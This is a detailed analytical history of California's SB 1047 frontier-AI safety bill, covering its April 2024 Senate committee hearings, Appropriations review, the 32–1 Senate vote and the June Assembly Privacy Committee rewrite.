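The Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 on 2 April 2024, and the Senate Governmental Organization Committee heard it three weeks later. Senators rarely doubted that powerful AI could be dangerous, but they were less sure that a state had the expertise to regulate it or that one state's rules would achieve much. Umberg, the Judiciary chair, was more concerned with how courts would interpret particular clauses.

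### The case each side made on 2 April

Umberg introduced the bill by saying that whatever California did would set the rules for the United States, and perhaps beyond, though he admitted this might sound like hubris. According to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener then said the bill aimed to promote the responsible development of very large models and increase competition in the AI industry. He argued that safety helps innovation because people will not adopt a technology they do not trust. He praised recent achievements, including the use of AI models to discover an antibiotic and to read manuscripts too fragile to open.

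Wiener stressed that the bill covered only systems that did not yet exist and would typically cost more than $100 million to train. He described their developers' duties as basic precautions, such as testing before release and protecting against cyberattacks. In his opening, he did not mention the judgement that developers had to make before training, which had been the focus of the written opposition.

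His first witness was Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old president of Encode Justice, which she had founded in San Jose in 2020. She said that society had failed to control social media and that she had seen her peers become addicted to screens and even be driven towards suicide. She feared that a handful of companies were now reshaping her generation's future without its consent. As examples of recent progress, she cited OpenAI's Sora, which makes realistic video from a short description, and Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording. Fake video and cloned voices were not among the harms that SB 1047 targeted.

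Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, addressed the bill more directly. He said that four years earlier OpenAI's language models had struggled to count to ten, and now AI systems could write software and steer robots. He cited the Biden administration's concern that the next generation of large models might help people attack critical infrastructure or develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He also mentioned recent demonstrations of AI agents writing code and acting on their own. Wiener had brought a third expert, Chris Painter, policy director of the testing organisation METR, to answer technical questions, but no senator asked him any. The committee therefore voted without hearing how a test for dangerous capabilities works.

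Ronak Daylami spoke first for the opposition, on behalf of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). She had earlier been chief consultant to the Assembly committee that would examine the bill in June. She said that CalChamber shared Wiener's goal but found the bill unworkable because its central terms were vague and some of its requirements might be technically impossible. She also objected that a developer could be liable even if an outsider had "jailbroken" its model, or bypassed its safeguards.

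The penalties help to explain this concern. According to CalChamber's report on the hearing, the maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. A court could also order a developer to delete a model that posed an imminent threat to public safety. CalChamber warned of criminal liability too, because developers would certify their safety findings under penalty of perjury.

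However, Daylami overstated the duty behind these penalties. She spoke of developers failing to block "any and all conceivably harmful uses", but the bill addressed catastrophic harms and mostly required reasonable safeguards against them. She ended by arguing that the bill could make Californians less safe by hampering companies whose AI might protect them from dangerous models built elsewhere. This would be a serious drawback if the bill slowed such work substantially, but she did not estimate how much it would.

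Jess Meyers of Chamber of Progress, a computer scientist and adjunct law professor, thought the state should regulate harmful applications of AI instead of the developers of models. She said that nobody could build a complex system free of hazards and that some of an AI model's decision-making was unclear even to the people who made it, so developers could hardly guarantee that a model would stay below the bill's hazard threshold. Her premise is sound, and it counts against demanding certainty before training. But it also supports the bill's requirement to test, because developers who cannot tell from a model's design what it will do have more reason to test it before release.

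Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute had registered their support right after Calvin, before the opposition spoke. After Meyers, the opponents who spoke were Dylan Hoffman of the trade group TechNet, a representative of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and Nicole Young, who gave no affiliation. A few minutes earlier, Young had spoken against Wiener's previous bill, on collecting health data about sexual orientation and gender identity.

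### The senators' questions

Senator Dave Min, who had a background in banking, asked whether California was competent to regulate AI. He said states supervise banks less well than the federal government, partly because they pay their regulators less, and that nobody was pleased with how California's regulators had handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. He expected AI to be at least as hard to regulate because its risks are complex and keep changing. If the state enforced its law badly, he said, companies could still cite their compliance in California to resist stricter rules elsewhere.

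Wiener answered that no government regulates perfectly and that California does some things very well, such as running its public university. He argued more convincingly that the bill required less of the state than bank supervision does, because it had no licences or advance approval. The state would therefore need fewer experts, but the Attorney General would still have to persuade a court that a developer's judgement had been unreasonable, and the new Frontier Model Division would have to review certifications and write guidance. Both tasks would require the specialists that Min doubted California could hire. Wiener accepted that the Department of Technology would need resources but did not say where they would come from.

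Min then suggested that lobbyists who opposed the bill might decide, once it was law, that it was easy to live with, and tell Congress that no federal law was necessary because California already had a strong one. Wiener replied that lobbyists had told him to leave the matter to Congress when he was working on SB 822, his 2018 law on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Six years later, Congress still had not acted. This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't address Min's worry that a state law might itself give Congress a reason to do nothing.

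Min voted aye anyway, because he thought AI would advance enormously before the Legislature had another chance. He advised Wiener, who chaired the Senate's budget committee, to cut the bill down to what the state could do well and afford.

Senator Roger Niello, a Republican, said that rules in other fields work within a state's borders even if nobody else adopts them, but a dangerous AI system could come from any of the other 49 states or from abroad. As an example of the danger, he cited HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Wiener said that he would prefer a law from Congress and a treaty that included China, but that California could have an unusual effect because so much AI development happened there. He also mentioned an agreement on AI safety that the United States and Britain had signed the day before, and said that at some point such efforts had to become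 law.

His answer works fairly well for the next few years, when only a handful of organisations could train models of the size the bill covered and several of the leading ones were Californian, but it does not help with models built abroad. Niello abstained rather than voting no because Revanur's remark that "all eyes are on California" suggested to him that the state might pass something that would guide others.

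Senator Aisha Wahab, who had worked in technology, spoke in favour of the bill and asked no questions. She described ransomware attacks on local governments that could not afford skilled staff, and said that the bill's $500 million damage threshold was very high. She also compared the positive safety determination to the environmental and equity reports that local governments already require. The comparison is useful because those reports also predict the effects of something not yet built. However, they can draw on many earlier projects of the same kind, which the developer of the first model covered by the bill would not have.

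Senator María Elena Durazo wanted the bill to deal with equity much more deliberately. She said that millions of Californians still had no internet connection, and that without a conscious effort AI would leave the same people behind. She had no specific amendment to suggest. Wiener pointed to CalCompute, the rules on pricing and whistleblowers, and a separate bill on algorithmic discrimination by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, none of which would provide internet access. Wiener then asked Chamber of Progress, whose members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Uber, why a group that represented the largest companies would complain that the bill favoured them.

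### Umberg's list

Umberg had to leave before the vote, but first he went through the problems he wanted Wiener to fix. The table lists these problems, Wiener's answers, and the changes Wiener reported three weeks later, which appear in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024).

| Umberg's concern | Wiener's answer on 2 April | Change he reported on 23 April |
|---|---|---|
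| The state could not put everything into operation by 1 January 2025 | Some parts could start later, but the safety duties should take effect quickly | None mentioned |
| The definitions of covered models and covered guidance were vague | Too much precision would lock the bill in | Clearer definition of covered guidance |
| The computing threshold might soon be out of date, so perhaps the Frontier Model Division should be able to change it | He had not considered this but would discuss it | The division may issue guidance on which models the bill covers |
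| The Attorney General needed "reasonable cause" to sue, an undefined term | Define it or take it out | None mentioned |
| Joint and several liability could fall on companies with little blame | He would work on limits for extreme cases | Provision deleted |
| Protection for good-faith errors clashed with liability for unreasonable determinations | The two needed harmonising | Relationship clarified |
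| A state agency, not the Judicial Council, would write jury instructions | He did not want to step on the council's toes | Council's authority clarified |
| The bill did not provide for punitive damages | He was happy to add them | Now available to the Attorney General |

These exchanges were friendlier than the table suggests. Wiener conceded most of the points at once, and he and Umberg had already discussed several of them in private. Umberg's questions did not all make the bill milder, since punitive damages would have exposed developers to more liability. Wiener defended punitive damages with the example of someone who built a model to shut off the country's water systems.

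Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect all the damages from any one of the parties responsible. Wiener wanted it because the party most to blame might be overseas and out of reach. Umberg gave the example of a company that was 1 per cent responsible but had to pay all the damages because the company responsible for the other 99 per cent was abroad. On 23 April Wiener said he had deleted the provision because existing law already imposed this kind of liability, which he did not mean to remove. If he was right, the company in Umberg's example could still have had to pay all the damages.

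The change to the threshold also fell short of Umberg's suggestion, because guidance can help a developer determine whether a model meets a definition but cannot change a number in a statute. The Assembly's June amendments revived his idea.

Umberg then asked Meyers how a bill that covered only the largest developers could favour big companies over small ones. She said that the bill exempted derivative models, which she described as models already on the market, while a new company training its own model would have to comply. This was a poor description of the exemption, which applied to copies and modified versions of other models. Google and a startup would have had the same duties if both trained a new model from scratch above the threshold, and startups that adapted existing models would also have benefited from the exemption.

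Her second, better argument cited Moore's Law: computing gets cheaper, so a threshold that affected only the largest companies in 2024 might soon affect newcomers. At the usual rate of a doubling every two years, a $100 million training run would still have cost about $50 million in 2026, far more than most startups could afford. But the April bill set its threshold in computing operations and had no minimum cost, so the cost of becoming a covered developer would have kept falling. Later versions added a test based on cost.

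Umberg called the concern legitimate and asked opponents to send him wording, "not a concept". He said the committee had so far received only two letters against the bill but "a bazillion phone calls". Wiener said he represented perhaps the largest concentration of AI startups in the world and would not promise amendments to fix a problem he did not think existed. He did commit to resolving the other matters with Umberg.

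### Who voted for the bill in Judiciary

Wahab moved the bill. The transcript does not show who voted aye, but the names can be inferred from the member list in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024). Niello had said he would not support the bill, and Senator Scott Wilk, the vice-chair, said on 23 April that he too had abstained. The nine ayes were therefore Umberg, Benjamin Allen, Angelique Ashby, Anna Caballero, Durazo, John Laird, Min, Henry Stern and Wahab, all Democrats. The two abstainers were the committee's only Republicans.

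Allen, Ashby, Caballero, Laird and Stern had said nothing about the bill. Stern's support is unsurprising, since the 16 April text of the California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists him as a coauthor. None of the nine formally attached conditions to an aye vote, though Umberg relied on Wiener's promise to resolve his concerns.

### Governmental Organization, 23 April

SB 1047 probably went to a second policy committee because it gave new work to a state department. The Department of Technology would have housed the Frontier Model Division and organised CalCompute. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee followed AI bills of this kind, and its background paper *California at the Forefront* lists several from the same two-year session. One, by the committee's chair, Senator Bill Dodd, would have set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence in the same department, but it did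 not get past the Appropriations Committee's suspense file.

According to the California Legislature's record of the bill, the committee's staff analysis is dated 19 April, three days after Wiener's latest amendments. Nobody mentioned the analysis during the discussion, and the committee asked for no amendments.

The hearing was brief. The committee did not yet have a quorum, and Wiener greeted his audience as "the two of you", meaning Dodd and Wilk, who was vice-chair of this committee as well. Dodd left during the presentation to present his own bill elsewhere and returned later.

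Wiener began with the amendments. Besides those in the table, he had strengthened the procedures for whistleblowers and clarified the definition of an AI safety incident, which developers would have to report to the state. CalChamber had complained that the definition included "unsafe" behaviour by a model without explaining the term.

Much of the rest repeated Wiener's speech of 2 April, with two additions. He said that Imbue, a startup that would have to comply with the bill, had written to support it without qualification. This was better evidence than support from startups that the bill would never cover. He also said that an AI model had generated tens of thousands of new toxins in 2022, some as dangerous as the worst nerve agents. That example shows that AI can help with chemical weapons, but SB 1047 would not have covered a similar model, since by Wiener's own account no existing model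 had reached the bill's threshold.

Olle, who on 2 April had only registered her support, was now a main witness and spoke about the concentration of power in the AI industry. She said a few companies controlled most of the computing capacity and so decided what anyone could build. She cited a British official's concern that more than 90 partnerships and investments in AI led back to six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia. She said CalCompute would let university researchers build large systems for noncommercial purposes, and compared it with California's public investment in stem cell research. Her argument for CalCompute was the fullest at either hearing, though it included no reason for the safety duties.

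Sunny Gandhi, vice-president of political affairs at Encode Justice, argued for the bill. He mentioned biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and said that governments had already failed young people on climate change, gun violence and mental health. Lea-Ann Tratten for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Klein for the Future of Life Institute, and Ari Kagan, a startup founder who was advising on the bill, registered support.

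Ben Golombek, filling in for a colleague, spoke for CalChamber as the only main opposition witness. Much of his statement matched Daylami's almost word for word, including her objection to "positive safety determinations", which Wiener had just referred to by their new name, the limited duty exemption. Golombek added that many of CalChamber's nearly 15,000 members were small businesses and that most of those it had heard from opposed the bill. TechNet's Hoffman also registered his opposition but thanked Wiener for being willing to make changes.

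Only one senator, Bob Archuleta, asked a question. He wanted to know whether developers were taking security seriously enough, and said that the Attorney General must be concerned about how to enforce the rules. Wiener replied that some companies already did what the bill required, including red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model behave dangerously. He wanted all of them to do it, and to act if a test showed, for example, that a model might shut down the power grid. He did not expect perfection. He said little in his reply about how the Attorney General would learn of a failure, and did not mention the bill's certifications, incident reports and whistleblower protections, which addressed this.

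Wilk then explained why he had changed his mind. He had abstained in the Judiciary Committee because the subject was over the heads of many legislators, himself included, and had since read a lot about AI. He said the federal government was not acting and he would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation". He did not mention the amendments, so they may not have influenced him. Dodd praised the amendments and recommended an aye vote.

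The committee voted later in the morning, once it had a quorum. Archuleta moved the bill, and the first roll call produced seven ayes, two short of a majority of the sixteen members. Dodd held the roll open, and further calls brought the total to eleven, with no noes, which matches LegiScan's record. Most of those eleven probably missed the discussion, since few members were present for it.

### A federal matter?

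At both hearings opponents argued that AI regulation belonged to the federal government. On 2 April Daylami asked for national consistency and warned against adding to an "already fragmenting" set of rules. In a report that week, CalChamber said that federal authorities were already dealing with the issue, and that a Californian division writing its own safety tests might contradict them. On 23 April Golombek said that the federal government was the right body to act and was already doing so through the AI Safety Institute at NIST. He thought states should let the institute finish before considering safety protocols tied to its standards.

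Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and probably would not. He asked those who wanted to leave the matter to Congress how many laws it had passed on social media and data privacy, despite years of professed support from both parties. He told Min that a California law would not prevent federal action, because Congress could override state law whenever it chose. He also told the second committee that an executive order lacked the full force of law and that a president could revoke one "in a heartbeat."

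This is a convincing answer to the claim that Congress should act first, because nobody at either hearing could point to a federal bill about to pass. It is less convincing against Golombek's proposal about timing. The institute could write standards without any new law, and California could have waited perhaps a year or two for them. But those standards would have bound nobody unless a legislature required companies to follow them, and SB 1047 already directed developers to take account of NIST's guidance. That reduced the risk of conflict, though the state's division could still have issued different rules.

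Wiener was right about the executive order. President Trump revoked Biden's orders on AI safety on his first day back in office, according to LEGIS1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), and in December 2025 he ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) described a House framework that was still only a proposal in June 2026, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* later reported plans for a Senate investigation and another bill.

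## Senate Appropriations and the Senate vote of 21 May 2024

In April Wiener accepted that the Department of Technology would need resources to carry out SB 1047, but did not say where they would come from. That was a question for the Senate Appropriations Committee, which took up the bill on 6 May and passed it on 16 May. The full Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, and Wiener was the only senator who spoke.

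### What a fiscal committee decides

The Judiciary and Governmental Organization committees had already considered whether SB 1047 was a good idea. The Appropriations Committee is supposed to ask how much a bill would cost the state, which fund would pay for it, and whether the state can afford it that year. Whether a developer could judge a model's dangers before training it, and whether 10^26 operations was a sensible threshold, were outside its remit.

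California had a budget deficit in 2024, and several senators mentioned the state's finances on the floor on 21 May. María Elena Durazo called it a difficult budget year, and Catherine Blakespear expected the deficit to cause significant cuts to the state's programme for safer cycling. A bill that created a new state office was an obvious place to save money.

Cost and policy are hard to separate, though, because the easiest way to make a bill cheaper is to make it do less. The CalMatters transcript of the floor session has several examples from the same month. Senator Steven Glazer's bill on small-business lending required finance companies to obtain licences until Appropriations reduced this to registration. Senator Brian Jones, a Republican who had voted against it in that committee, said he would now vote aye because of the amendments. A bill by Senator Anthony Portantino to let refugees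 pay in-state tuition came out of Appropriations covering only three community colleges.

Appropriations can also broaden a bill after the policy committees have finished with it. In the education committee, Senator Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh had supported a bill that abolished one assessment for new teachers. She opposed it on the floor because Appropriations had amended it to abolish a second one, on teaching children to read.

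SB 1047 was less vulnerable to this kind of trimming than Glazer's bill. It had no licensing requirement to remove, because Wiener had decided from the start that developers would assess their own models. However, it still gave the state a lot of work.

### Where the costs lay

The Frontier Model Division would have been the main regular expense. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, it would have had to review certifications, write guidance, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The reviewing and advising would have grown with the number of developers, which was expected to be small. But writing good safety standards takes about as much work for three developers as for thirty, and the division would have needed specialists whom Senator Dave Min had doubted the state could hire.

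To pay for this, the bill would have let the division charge fees, according to the text posted by CalMatters. The fees would have gone into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, and the Legislature would have had to appropriate the money before anyone could spend it. But no model crossed the computing threshold until 2025, so the division would have had few or no developers to charge while the state was hiring staff and writing its first guidance. Taxpayers would probably have had to advance the money.

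Fees could plausibly have covered the division later. Suppose it cost $5 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally. Each would pay $1 million, or 1 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run. That is affordable, but the regulator could lose a fifth of its fee income if one developer left the state. The Future of Life Institute had worried about private donations to CalCompute, and relying on fees raises a similar concern. The danger is smaller here because companies can't withhold a compulsory fee and the Legislature would have controlled the spending.

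The Attorney General's costs were harder to predict because they depended on how many developers broke the law, and no developer was yet subject to it. If every developer complied, the Attorney General would have spent little beyond the cost of reading the division's advice. A single contested case could have been expensive, since the state would have had to prove that a developer's technical judgement was unreasonable, and the defendant would have been a company rich enough to train a frontier model.

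Penalties might have recovered some of the state's costs. Under the percentages CalChamber reported in April, a developer that had spent $100 million on a model, excluding labour, could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. But a careful budget office would not count on that income, because it depended on winning in court and the bill was meant to prevent violations. The costs to the courts were also uncertain, though on a smaller scale. With so few developers, the courts could expect few cases, but each would probably need expert witnesses and a good deal of a judge's time.

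CalCompute was potentially the bill's largest expense, but it was probably the easiest for a fiscal committee to accept because it could not start without a later budget appropriation. A vote for SB 1047 did not commit the state to buying any chips. The decision to fund the cluster would have come later, in competition with everything else in the budget. The committee's approval is therefore weak evidence of whether senators would have paid for a cluster large enough to be useful to university researchers.

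Some of the provisions that cost the state money were removed over the summer. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) summarises the final version, which had no Frontier Model Division. Developers instead reported to the Attorney General, and a Board of Frontier Models in the Government Operations Agency approved changes to the definition of a covered model. The final bill also provided for a consortium to write a framework for CalCompute and report to the Legislature by the start of 2026, but this depended on an appropriation.

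### The suspense file, 6 to 16 May

Wiener amended the bill again on 30 April, and committee staff published their fiscal analysis on 3 May. At the first hearing, on 6 May, the committee voted 7–0 to place SB 1047 on its suspense file. Under its rules, the committee sends a bill there if it would cost the General Fund at least $50,000 a year, or other state funds at least $150,000. Hiring one or two employees is enough to reach those figures, so the unanimous vote was routine.

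The industry coalition led by CalChamber sent the committee its letter of opposition on 8 May, after the only hearing at which witnesses could testify. The committee takes no testimony when it decides the suspense file. The letter could still have influenced members and staff in private, where these decisions are largely worked out, but nobody would have to answer it in public.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee published its decisions on 16 May. It passed SB 1047 with amendments by 5 votes to 0, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024). The list covers 341 Senate bills. The committee held back about one in four of the first 200 or so, which ended most of them, so SB 1047's passage was not a formality. Wiener's position as chair of the Senate's budget committee may have helped, but Appropriations held his bills on field drug tests and supervised psychedelic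 therapy the same day.

Three other AI bills on the list passed 7–0. Two were by Senator Steve Padilla, one setting risk standards for automated systems that the state buys and the other creating an AI research hub. The third was Senator Bill Dodd's Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, which concerned state agencies' use of AI. The committee held Senator Angelique Ashby's SB 970, another AI bill. SB 1047 and Senator Josh Becker's AI Transparency Act, which both placed duties on AI companies, passed 5–0, with two members not voting.

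LegiScan records those two members as absent for the 5–0 vote on SB 1047, but they were probably present, because all seven members voted on at least eight other Wiener bills that passed the same day, some 7–0 and some 5–2. The committee had five Democrats and two Republicans, so party-line votes normally ended 5–2, and the 5–0 result most likely means that both Republicans chose not to vote. They seem to have been willing to let the state regulate its own use of AI, but unwilling to vote for or against rules for private developers.

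The Legislature printed the amended text that same day, a Thursday, and gave the bill its second reading the following Monday. The analysis for the full Senate is also dated that Monday, so senators had it for about a day before they voted.

### Wiener's speech

SB 1047 was the fourth bill the Senate took up in its evening session on Tuesday 21 May. When senators returned from a 45-minute dinner break at about half past six, Glazer, who was presiding, told them that they had finished 75 bills and would continue until they reached 110.

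Wiener said the bill was meant to promote responsible development of very large AI models and to support competition and innovation. He said that leading scientists, engineers and business leaders had repeatedly warned of severe consequences if nobody took precautions, and that two of the most cited machine-learning researchers of all time supported the bill. He presumably meant Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed it in February. He argued that California had "an indispensable role to play" because Congress was not acting and the future of President Biden's executive order was in doubt.

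Wiener described the developers' duties as basic precautions, such as testing before release and cybersecurity. As in April, he said that the bill covered only systems more powerful than any in existence, which would currently cost more than $100 million to train. That cost would fall as computing became cheaper, as Jess Meyers of Chamber of Progress had pointed out to the Judiciary Committee, but Wiener did not address her point here.

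Wiener's speech gave an incomplete account of the bill. He didn't explain what the severe consequences might be or mention biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, which he had discussed in committee. He also left out the kill switch, the Frontier Model Division, the penalties, and the exemption for developers who could rule out dangerous capabilities in advance. He did not mention that the bill had registered opposition, although senators presenting uncontroversial bills that day made a point of saying that theirs had none. He listed the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce among the bill's supporters, alongside several AI startups and AI safety organisations. Naming the chamber was a good choice for an audience that might otherwise assume that business was united behind the state chamber.

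In the speech, Wiener made a new promise to keep changing the bill in the Assembly so that it affected "only the truly largest and most powerful models", saying that he had received feedback from the open-source and startup communities. On 2 April he had refused to promise Umberg amendments about startups because he did not think the problem existed. On 21 May he still maintained that the bill had always been meant for the largest models, but he now accepted that its wording might not be enough to reassure smaller developers. This change of position came before the louder public campaign of the summer.

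Glazer then asked whether any member wanted to be heard, and nobody did. The secretary called the roll and called the absent members once more. Glazer announced 32 ayes and one no.

### Why nobody debated it

Fatigue alone does not explain the silence. The senators had taken up 78 bills and had more than 30 to go, but they still debated the next one, Blakespear's ban on thick plastic grocery bags. Senator Monique Limón spoke in support, Durazo asked what shops did with the ten cents they charge per bag, and Senator Brian Dahle, a Republican, spoke against it. Dahle also spoke that day against bills on housing lawsuits, company ownership and household chemicals. He often complained that regulation was driving businesses out of California, but he did not make that argument about SB 1047, where CalChamber would have welcomed it.

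Senators did argue about AI later that evening, over SB 1446, a bill by Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas that set staffing rules for shops with self-checkout machines. An earlier version would also have required employers to assess the effects of AI and similar technology before adopting it. Umberg, the Judiciary chair, objected to the AI provisions, and he and Smallwood-Cuevas negotiated until about ten minutes before the debate. She agreed to replace the assessment with a requirement that employers give 60 days' notice of technology that would eliminate or significantly change jobs. Dahle and Senator Kelly Seyarto, another Republican, still attacked the bill at length, and Dahle complained that senators were voting on wording they had not seen.

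On the same evening, senators insisted on removing an assessment before deployment from SB 1446, a bill about shops, and passed SB 1047 without comment, although its central duty was such an assessment. SB 1446 would have burdened Walmart, Target and every large supermarket chain, with consequences any senator could picture, while SB 1047 affected a handful of companies and models that did not yet exist. SB 1047 also raised questions that many senators found difficult, as Senator Scott Wilk had admitted in April. Umberg had already received most of the changes he had asked for.

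The Senate treated another AI bill similarly. Becker's AI Transparency Act had passed that afternoon without debate, also by 32 votes to 1. In a short speech, Becker told the story of a family in his district who sent bail money to a fraudster because they believed they had spoken to their son.

### The one no and the seven who did not vote

The transcript lists no names for the SB 1047 roll call, and the senator who voted no gave no reason on the floor. The vote totals are still informative when compared with those of other bills. The table shows Becker's bill and four that the Senate considered just before or after SB 1047, with the earlier votes in the Appropriations Committee.

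| Bill | Subject | Appropriations, 16 May | Full Senate, 21 May | No vote in the full Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | Labelling of AI-generated content | 5–0 | 32–1 | 7 |
| SB 1016 | Health data on Latino subgroups | 5–0 | 34–0 | 6 |
| SB 1032 | Forgiving affordable-housing loans | 5–2 | 31–7 | 2 |
| SB 1047 | Frontier AI models | 5–0 | 32–1 | 7 |
| SB 1053 | Plastic grocery bags | 5–2 | 30–7 | 3 |
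| SB 1180 | Paying for emergency medical services | 5–0 | 34–0 | 6 |

The Senate had 40 members, 32 of them Democrats. One Democrat, Benjamin Allen, was away for the birth of his child, so at least one of the 32 ayes for SB 1047 must have come from a Republican. This was most likely Wilk, who had come to support the bill in the Governmental Organization Committee. If every Democrat present voted aye, then one of the other seven Republicans voted no and six did not vote, which together with Allen accounts for all seven members who did not vote. The totals would also allow a Democrat to have abstained and a second Republican to have voted aye, but nothing in the committee votes suggests that.

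Most of the senators who did not vote on SB 1047 were probably in or near the chamber, since 38 senators voted on the bill immediately before it and 37 on the one immediately after. In the table, the bills with two missing votes in Appropriations were the ones with six or seven missing votes on the floor, whatever their subject. Republicans seem to have regularly abstained on bills that they did not support but saw no need to fight. Senator Roger Niello had taken this position on SB 1047 in April.

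The 32 to 1 result looks less one-sided given that it was close to a party-line vote in which most of the minority abstained. Abstaining carries less political risk for a senator than voting no, because it does not create a record of opposing an AI safety bill. Choosing one over the other would not have changed the outcome, since the bill needed only 21 ayes.

### How much weight the vote can bear

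Supporters could fairly cite the vote as evidence that SB 1047 had broad backing, and it showed that no senator was prepared to argue against the bill in May. It is weaker evidence that the Senate had examined the bill and approved of its contents, because two policy committees had done most of the examination, and few members of the second had been present for the discussion.

A vote in the first house is also partly a vote to let a bill continue, as several senators said about other bills that day. Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil still had doubts about paying unemployment benefits to strikers, but supported that bill to give it "an opportunity to leave our house and continue in the process". Umberg voted for the self-checkout bill because Smallwood-Cuevas had promised to amend it in the Assembly. Wiener made a similar offer on SB 1047, promising to keep listening to startups and open-source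 developers. A senator with reservations about SB 1047 could reasonably expect to see it again, since the Senate would have to approve any changes the Assembly made.

The Senate voted on the bill again on 29 August, after far more companies, researchers and members of Congress had come out against it over the summer, and approved the final version by 30 votes to 9. That was two fewer ayes and eight more noes than in May, so most of the new noes probably came from senators who had not voted then. The summer's campaign seems to have persuaded Republicans who had not voted to oppose the bill openly, without swaying many Democrats. Those Republicans opposed it even though the Assembly had by then dropped the Frontier Model Division, which suggests that publicity and lobbying influenced them more than the changes in the text.

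Nearly as many senators voted for SB 1047 three months after the May vote, when hardly anyone in the Capitol could have missed the argument over it. That also counts against the view that senators passed it the first time only because they had not noticed what it was, though that may be true of some of them.

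## How Assembly Privacy staff rewrote the bill in June 2024

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was the first Assembly committee to take up SB 1047, and it probably changed the bill more than any Senate committee had. Wiener had already amended the bill on 5 June, and MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described those changes as a response to industry groups' concerns. The committee's staff rewrote most of the main duties in the 5 June version and published the result, with their reasons, on 17 June, the day before the hearing.

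### A different kind of analysis

Senate Judiciary staff had suggested changes for Wiener to consider, but Assembly Privacy staff had amendments ready. Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, the committee's chief consultant, prepared the 36-page analysis. They reprinted about five pages of the Senate's background on AI risk, said they would not repeat the Senate's discussion, and explained the committee's own amendments in about four pages. The explanations do not always match the bill text that follows, which runs about fifteen pages with additions and deletions marked.

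The analysis therefore partly defends the bill. It opens with a passage from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from earlier that month which staff attributed to current and former OpenAI employees. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that losing control of AI systems could end in human extinction. Staff repeated the phrase "effective oversight" when they called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight". The letter asked companies to be more open about risks, so it supports the bill's reporting duties and whistleblower protections. It has little bearing on the main dispute, which was whether a developer can test a model for catastrophic uses.

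Staff said the bill had caused much "consternation, and misconception" but that its requirements "are not onerous". They argued that it affected only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that its risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. They added that developers needed a shutdown capability only for models they controlled, so the open-source community could "rest easy" about the models it downloaded. Staff also denied that the bill set up state licensing, banned models above a certain size, or created exorbitant costs for startups that wanted to train large models.

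It is true that no version of the bill banned models by size. The $100 million figure is nearly right, but staff listed an exception in their own summary. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also became a developer, however little it spent. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million. The claim about startups is hard to judge because staff did not estimate the cost of the protocol, the tests or the audits.

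If developers already tested their models, more testing would cost them little, but unlike voluntary testing, the bill would have exposed them to a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model. A senior officer would also have had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. CalChamber's letter, which staff excerpted in the analysis, was largely about these legal risks. The committee's amendments required the officer to certify more, including how he or she had checked compliance, which documents he or she had reviewed, and which outsiders the company had relied on.

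### Deleting the limited duty exemption

The committee's largest change was to remove the limited duty exemption, which had freed developers from most of the bill's duties if they could show that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The bill had called this exemption a positive safety determination until Wiener renamed it in April.

Staff found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before training it, "that is, before it exists". They quoted CalChamber's catch-22 argument to explain why they thought the bill put developers in an impossible position. Senate Judiciary staff had rejected the same argument in April, because a developer that could not clear its model could still train it with precautions.

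The bill's wording changed between the two analyses, but the change should have weakened the objection.

| Text | Before training, the developer | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | must determine whether it can make a positive safety determination | can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability |
| 16 April | may determine whether the model qualifies for a limited duty exemption | can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability |
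| 5 June | may determine whether the model qualifies for a limited duty exemption | can give reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability |
| 20 June | makes no such determination, but must write a safety protocol | the protocol gives reasonable assurance against a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

The determination had been optional since the Legislature's 16 April revision. The standard also became easier to meet by June, when the bill stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty.

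CalChamber had updated the terms in its letter but kept its argument, including the claim that a developer "cannot train a model until such a determination is made". That claim was false for every version of the bill. The 5 June text, which Assembly staff reprinted with the deletions marked, let a developer without an exemption train its model once it had taken precautions, then required tests after training to find out whether the exemption applied. Assembly staff accepted the objection even though this text gave it almost no support. Senate staff had rejected it under earlier wording that supported it slightly more.

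Assembly staff still had a fair point, though a smaller one than CalChamber's. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post that set out the bill's steps as a flowchart, also raised the difficulty of ruling out an ability in an untrained model. Comparing a new model with one already known to be safe was little help at the frontier, and Senate staff themselves had expected most developers not to qualify for the exemption. Because few developers could claim it in advance and it caused so much argument, it made sense to cut it.

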